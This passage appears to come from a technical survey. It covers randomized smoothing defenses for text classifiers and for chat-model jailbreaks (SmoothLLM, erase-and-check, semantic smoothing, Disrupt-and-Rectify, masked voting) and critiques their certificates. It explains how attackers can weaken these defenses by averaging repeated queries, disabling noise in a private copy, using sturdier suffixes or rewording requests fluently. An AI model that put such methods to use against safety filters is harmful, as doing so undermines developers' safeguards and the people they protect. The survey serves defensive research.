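Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and both gradients have length 5. Each score then has a standard deviation of 0.1, which in an earlier example reversed the order of two similarly important words 36% of the time. In one of Hoang's news items, "Airlines" was the most important word for the original classifier, but adding noise put "Yesterday" first.

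The theorem also shows the defense's weakness, which is that the noise doesn't change the mean. An attacker can repeat both queries n times and average the results, which divides the variance by n. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the expected importance is close to what the attacker would measure without the defense.

### Noise in hidden states or in words

Hoang and colleagues compared AdvFooler with single random copies of the text made by SAFER's synonym replacement and RanMASK's word masking. Changing words shifted the classifier's loss much more than adding noise inside the network did. On film reviews under three attacks, accuracy ranged from 15.6% to 19.5% with masking, 18.5% to 28.2% with synonyms, and 40.7% to 49.1% with AdvFooler. The comparison favours AdvFooler, because the other two methods normally rely on retraining and voting. It does show, though, that a defender can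 reduce hidden-layer noise to a level an ordinary classifier can tolerate, which is much harder to do when changing whole words.

The position of the noise also matters. BERT's prediction is based on the representation of a marker at the start of the text. Adding noise only to that representation gave 49.1% accuracy on film reviews attacked with TextFooler, compared with 30.2% when noise was added at every position and 27.8% when it was added to the input embeddings.

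With retraining and voting restored, SAFER and RanMASK were competitive again. All the defenses below use BERT, and the last column gives the time needed to classify the film-review test set without an attack:

| Defense | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 46.5% | 11.9% | 8.9% | 75 s |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% | 40.7% | 77 s |
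| SAFER | 46.7% | 51.4% | 50.5% | 43.1% | 1,772 s |
| RanMASK | 54.6% | 61.1% | 35.8% | 33.1% | 1,752 s |

AdvFooler's main advantage is its speed. RSMI scored 51.4% on reviews under TextFooler in the same setup, but took 1,015 seconds. AdvFooler also combines well with adversarial training. On news items, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained BERT under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2%.

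### When the attacker repeats each query

These results assume an attacker who submits each text once. In an appendix, Hoang and colleagues modified TextBugger and TextFooler to average over repeated queries. They first kept the usual limit on the total number of queries, which is 50 per token of the text, and then raised it tenfold:

| Texts and attack | No defense | AdvFooler, no averaging | Averaging, usual limit | Averaging, ten times the limit |
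|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| News, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Reviews, TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |
| Reviews, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |

Under the usual query limit, averaging made the attacks less successful because they ran out of queries before finding an adversarial example. With ten times as many queries, averaging removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's benefit on news items, but only 11 to 21% of it on film reviews. Reviews are longer, so the attacker has more words to rank and more combinations to try, and the attacks may have run out of queries again.

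Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical use. This conclusion is reasonable for a service that limits queries and can stop one person from opening many accounts. On news items, however, most of the protection came from increasing the number of queries the attack needed.

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can avoid this extra work by switching off the noise in a private copy. Hoang and colleagues tested this with HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. When HotFlip worked through the noisy network, AdvFooler's accuracy was 60.8% on news items and 84.4% on reviews. When they instead designed the attacks on the undefended BERT classifier and submitted the finished texts to AdvFooler, accuracy was only 48.3% and 77.3%. The first test therefore overstates the protection, as the same kind of test did for random rewriting. The noise still undoes some finished attacks,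 since accuracy without a defense was 37.7% and 59.3%.

### Denoising the last hidden layer

DiffuseDef leaves the attacker less noise to average out, because the defender does the averaging. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, adapt diffusion purification from images to the hidden states of a text classifier. They train one extra layer to predict Gaussian noise added to the final hidden states of ordinary texts. At prediction time, the defender does the following:

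1. Run the text through the network once, up to its last hidden layer.
2. Make ten copies of the hidden states and add a little noise to each.
3. Use the extra layer to remove noise from every copy in five steps.
4. Average the ten results and classify the average.

Only the extra layer has to run repeatedly. The whole procedure takes about six times as much computation as plain BERT, compared with ten times for a vote over ten complete runs.

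Li and colleagues added DiffuseDef to an adversarially trained BERT classifier. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 54.7% to 84.5% on news items and from 44.2% to 82.1% on film reviews, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On news items, accuracy under attack was 64.2% without the averaging and 57.1% without the denoising.

The attacks did worse with averaging, even though it makes the scores less random, which should help the attacker. This is likely because a single noisy copy sometimes gets a text wrong by chance, and an attack that makes hundreds of queries benefits from every such error. DiffuseDef's robustness therefore can't come mainly from confusing the attacker with random scores. But the defense also reduces the largest score drop that removing a word can cause, and Raina and colleagues showed that small score changes can stop TextFooler even when the classifier's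 answers are no more robust.

Attacks that use the network's gradients don't depend on these scores in the same way. On film reviews, two such attacks reduced DiffuseDef's accuracy to 50.3% and 28.2%, and that of the adversarially trained classifier alone to 15.5% and 3.4%. The improvement is still large, but 28.2% is a much better guide to worst-case robustness than the 82.1% under TextFooler.

Even those attacks may be too weak. In the same tests on news items, RSMI kept 79.6% accuracy under a gradient attack but only 52.6% under TextFooler. An attacker who knows the weights can also run TextFooler, so the gradient attack must have missed adversarial examples that such an attacker could find. RSMI's masking is a plausible cause, since the choice of which words to hide has no useful gradient.

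The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published attack designed specifically against DiffuseDef or three similar defenses. Attacks using exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images by 28 points. These gradients should be much easier to compute for DiffuseDef, because they pass through five runs of one small layer instead of hundreds of runs of a full diffusion model.

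## Perturbing prompts to language models and voting over the answers

A chat model writes text instead of picking a label, and its developers want it to refuse harmful requests however someone words them. Defenders have adapted random copies and majority votes to stop jailbreaks, but the problem differs from text classification in several ways. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that the attacker has no reason to make the change hard to notice, and may add a string longer than the request itself. There is also no single correct answer to vote for, so the defender votes on whether the answers are harmful. And the only mistake that matters to an attacker is the model answering a harmful request, since nobody gains much by getting a harmless one refused.

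### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) started from the observation that the suffixes GCG appends to harmful requests usually fail when some of their characters are changed. Unchanged, the suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, another open chat model. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters, by inserting random ones or overwriting a continuous stretch, reduced the success rate to below 1%.

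The defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM changes the whole prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy. The defender can insert random characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous stretch.
3. Let the model answer every copy.
4. Judge whether each answer is harmful. The simplest judge looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as harmful. Other tests used a second language model.
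5. Take the majority verdict, and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

With scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG's success rate was below 1% on both models.

Two copies gave much less protection. With 10% of the characters changed, GCG still succeeded on 13.9% to 39.8% of requests to Vicuna, depending on the type of change. SmoothLLM treats a tie as a failed attack, so these attacks must have succeeded on both copies, and the success rate on a single copy can't have been lower. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate below 1% for damaged suffixes. The discrepancy may arise because the lower figure came from the complete vote, as the appendix describes, or because SmoothLLM also garbles the request. In one published example, the model replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and the phrase-matching judge counted this as harmful because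 it contained no apology.

SmoothLLM is less effective against fluent jailbreaks, such as those from PAIR. With ten copies and 5% of the characters changed, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. In the same test, a perplexity filter, which uses no random copies, did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG. GCG's average success rate over four models was 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM. Against PAIR, SmoothLLM did better than the filter, with an average attack success rate of 21% compared with 36%.

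Random typos also make ordinary answers worse. PIQA is a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on it fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the changes formed one stretch and to 64.3% when they were scattered. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 33.8% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues nonetheless consider the defended and undefended results close.

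They also tried a variant that sometimes returns the model's answer to the original prompt. This restored performance on an instruction-following test to the level of the undefended model. As published, the variant returns that answer when the vote indicates that the attack has failed, which would give the attacker the harmful answer after all. The rule makes sense only if reversed, so that the model answers the original prompt when none of the copies led to a refusal. The experiments presumably used that version.

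### What the vote adds

Let α be the probability that the random changes in one copy neutralize the attack. The copies are independent, so the probability that more than half of them neutralize it is

P = Σ C(N, t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t above N/2

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, at least six must neutralize the attack, which happens 97% of the time. SmoothLLM's rule for ties raises this to 99.4%. These are the probabilities of a strict majority:

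| α | 1 copy | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 63% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 17% | 13% |

Voting helps only if a single copy already stops the attack more than half the time. Otherwise it mostly removes the lucky escapes.

SmoothLLM needs N answers from the model instead of one, far fewer than the 100,000 noisy copies that Cohen and colleagues classified to certify an image. On Vicuna, the running time rose only from about 3.5 seconds with two copies to 4.2 seconds with ten, presumably because the processor handled the copies in parallel.

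### A guarantee that assumes a fragile attack

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working if at least k of its characters change and keeps working otherwise. α is then the probability that the random perturbation changes at least k of the suffix's characters.

On Llama 2, the attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, of which 96 belonged to the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters means 16 replacements, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, α comes to 0.79, close to the example above. With 5%, there are only eight replacements and all of them would have to land in the suffix, so α is below 1%. (The published formula contains a counting error. It chooses the affected characters from among the replaced ones instead of from the suffix. These figures use the correct count.)

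The Gaussian certificate for images covers every change below a certain L2 norm, however the attacker found it. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if the attack fails once k characters of its suffix are changed, and the defender can't check this for a suffix nobody has seen yet. The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix that still works after k changes, even a very short one. The result explains why voting works against fragile suffixes, but it doesn't show that attackers can't find sturdier ones.

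Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with seven billion parameters. They found no number of changes at which attacks suddenly stopped working. Success rates declined gradually instead. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted this curve:

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

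Their certificate, published in November 2025, therefore allows the attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. This makes α at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more changes land in the suffix.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05. The curve drops below 5% between five and six changes, so k is 6. If the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, the defender changes 24 characters, and at least six of these are in the suffix 97.8% of the time. So α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies to stop the attack with 95% probability, but by their formula two would be enough, since both would fail to stop it only about 0.5% of the time.

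But the formula treats all suffixes as equally fragile, whereas the curve is an average over many of them. Suppose one suffix in twenty works however much the prompt is perturbed, and the others fail after any perturbation. The average success rate is 5%, but that one suffix wins every vote, no matter how many copies the defender makes. The certificate also assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. Defenders also have to measure the curve again for each model and type of attack.

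### Erasing part of the prompt and checking the rest

Erase-and-check, the defense that Kumar and colleagues proposed, has a stronger guarantee. It requires no assumption that the attack is fragile, only a limit d on the number of tokens the attacker has added. The defender needs a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. For text added at the end, the procedure is as follows:

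1. Run the filter on the complete prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker has added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that recognizes the original will therefore catch the attack, whatever the added tokens are. Certified accuracy is at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so defenders can measure it without running any attacks. On a standard collection of such requests, that accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained on examples from the same collection.

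One flagged version is enough to reject a prompt, so there is no vote. The attacker's additions therefore need to disappear from only one version, whereas random deletion must remove them from enough copies to leave a correct majority. Huang and colleagues used the same asymmetry when they lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. But a single false alarm also rejects a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each version 1% of the time, independently of the others, checking 21 versions would reject 19% of harmless prompts. False alarms were rarer in Kumar's tests, where 97% of safe prompts passed with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT at d = 20. However, Kumar's group had generated these safe prompts itself, and usefulness fell much more in later tests on more varied instructions.

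The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens:

- **At the end.** The filter runs d + 1 times, or 21 times for d = 20.
- **In one block anywhere.** There are up to n·d blocks to remove from a prompt of n tokens, which makes 1,000 for a 50-token prompt and d = 20.
- **Scattered through the prompt.** The defender has to remove every possible set of up to d tokens. With 30 tokens and d = 3, that already takes 4,526 checks.

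A randomized version, RandEC, saves time by checking only some of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of GCG attacks in 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it has no certificate. If the filter flagged only the exact original request, RandEC would have detected about 30% of the attacks. The filter must therefore also flag many versions of the request with a few tokens missing or a few adversarial tokens still attached.

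None of these guarantees covers an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, on six open models. They conclude that the certificates for these two depend on the attack occupying a limited part of the prompt that the defender can disrupt or remove. If the hostile request is written in fluent, ordinary language, there is no such part, and protection depends on how well the model refuses. Among attacks of the same kind, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense.

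### Rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning

Paraphrasing can alter a fluent jailbreak more than typos do while leaving an ordinary question readable. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, keep SmoothLLM's vote but replace its random character changes with seven kinds of rewriting. The model itself corrects the spelling, puts the verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. Because the model samples its words randomly, each version is slightly different.

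A small additional network chooses how to rewrite each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on jailbreaks and ordinary instructions, rewarding it when the language model refused the jailbreaks and correctly followed the instructions. It learned to choose summaries and reformatting more often for jailbreaks, and small corrections more often for ordinary prompts. The choice therefore depends on whether a prompt looks hostile, much as a detector's output would.

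These are results for Vicuna with 13 billion parameters. The attack figures are success rates on 50 harmful requests. The last two columns measure ordinary usefulness, as the share of precise instructions the model followed and the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer:

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
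| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0% | 46% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Vote, random kind of rewriting | 8% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Vote, learned choice | 2% | 20% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Voting over paraphrases was not clearly more robust than using a single paraphrase, and choosing the type of rewriting at random was less robust than always summarizing. A learned choice of rewriting was only slightly more robust than summarizing, but it preserved far more usefulness because it left most ordinary prompts nearly unchanged. It was trained on GCG, PAIR and the same type of precise instructions, so those columns favour it. It also did well in the last column, where the answers came from a collection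 it wasn't trained on.

Semantic smoothing has no certificate. Each copy requires one call to rewrite the prompt and another to answer it, so ten copies require 20 calls, plus ten more if a language model judges the answers.

### Damaging the prompt and then repairing it

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduced Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. It combines SmoothLLM with semantic smoothing and is modelled on denoised smoothing for images. The defender randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters or words in copies of the prompt, then has a language model repair each copy using one of the seven kinds of rewriting. The repair is meant to turn gibberish back into the kind of text the defended model saw in training. The defended model then answers the repaired copies. If most of the answers are refusals, the defender returns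 one of those refusals. Otherwise, the defended model answers the original prompt.

Lin and colleagues tested the defense on a smaller Vicuna model, with seven billion parameters:

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 19.3% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 2.2% | 22% | 35.4% |
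| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 30.5% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice | 0% | 20% | 36.7% |

Damaging the copies without repairing them left GCG with a success rate of 7.2%, so the repair helped. Damaging the prompt before rewriting it added much less. With the learned choice, PAIR's success rate fell only from 22% to 20% on Vicuna, but from 24% to 12% on GPT-3.5.

The comparison of usefulness is less informative because SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing return answers to altered prompts, while Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing answers the original prompt if it passes the vote. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing can therefore lose usefulness only by refusing harmless prompts. A variant of SmoothLLM with a similar rule also followed instructions as well as the undefended model, so the rule may explain much of Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing's advantage.

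The figures in both tables come from jailbreaks prepared against undefended models, and such defenses generally stop fewer attacks when the attacker designs attacks against them.

The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about the vote. It states that the defense stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

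For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem's bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that about 0.70 is enough. For two copies, the bound would require a probability above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem also doesn't show that α is high enough for any particular attack. To connect α to the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals increase at least in proportion to the damage, and they call the rate a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee a minimum increase in refusals. As with SmoothLLM, the guarantee depends on the attack being easy to disrupt.

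With ten copies, an accepted prompt needs ten calls for the repairs, ten for the answers and one for the final answer, not counting the judge. This took 7.7 seconds, versus 0.7 seconds for a single run. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and were almost as effective against GCG on Llama 2, with attack success rates of 0.5% to 1.0%, depending on the type of damage.

### Training the model to read incomplete prompts

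The defenses described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Cheng and colleagues instead train the model to handle the randomness, as developers do for image classifiers. Their defense, published in February 2026, hides a random selection of the user's tokens but always keeps the system's instructions and formatting visible. It stops the network from attending to the hidden tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their positions and the input doesn't need a blank symbol that was absent from training.

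In the training step, called noise-augmented alignment tuning, the developers fine-tune the model to recognize or refuse harmful requests from partial prompts, varying the share of hidden tokens. At prediction time, the defender takes a vote over many randomly masked copies. These are the results for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters:

| User's tokens kept | GCG success | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Time per prompt |
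|---|---|---|---|
| All (no defense) | 84.2% | 96.5% | 0.85 s |
| 70% | 1.2% | 94.1% | 1.95 s |
| 50% | 0.5% | 86.5% | 2.05 s |
| 30% | 0.1% | 68.2% | 2.15 s |

Keeping 70% of the tokens seems to give strong protection with little downside, but the comparison doesn't include the fine-tuned model without masks and votes. Further training on harmful requests may by itself have made the model refuse more often. It is also unclear what the third column measures. Cheng and colleagues say they tested harmless prompts with MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but another table lists MMLU accuracy as only 67.9% with 70% of the tokens kept. Their text and tables also give different results for SmoothLLM.

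The reported certificates are wrong. Let ρ be the probability that a random mask hides all the tokens the attacker has changed. The theorem requires the leading verdict's margin to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), the same condition as for other votes of this kind. If the defender keeps 70% of the tokens, the mask hides a single changed token with probability 0.3, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4. A margin can't exceed 1, so the vote can't certify even one changed token. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 14.6 certified tokens against GCG at this setting. Even their mistaken condition allows no more than seven, because 100,000 masked copies can't establish a margin close enough to 1 to certify more.

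A correct certificate is possible only if the defender hides more than half of the user's tokens. It would cover at most one changed token if the defender kept 30% of them, and at most six if the defender kept 10%. With 10% kept, however, the model answered only 34.2% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Like RanMASK's guarantee, the certificate also wouldn't cover a suffix that makes the prompt longer.
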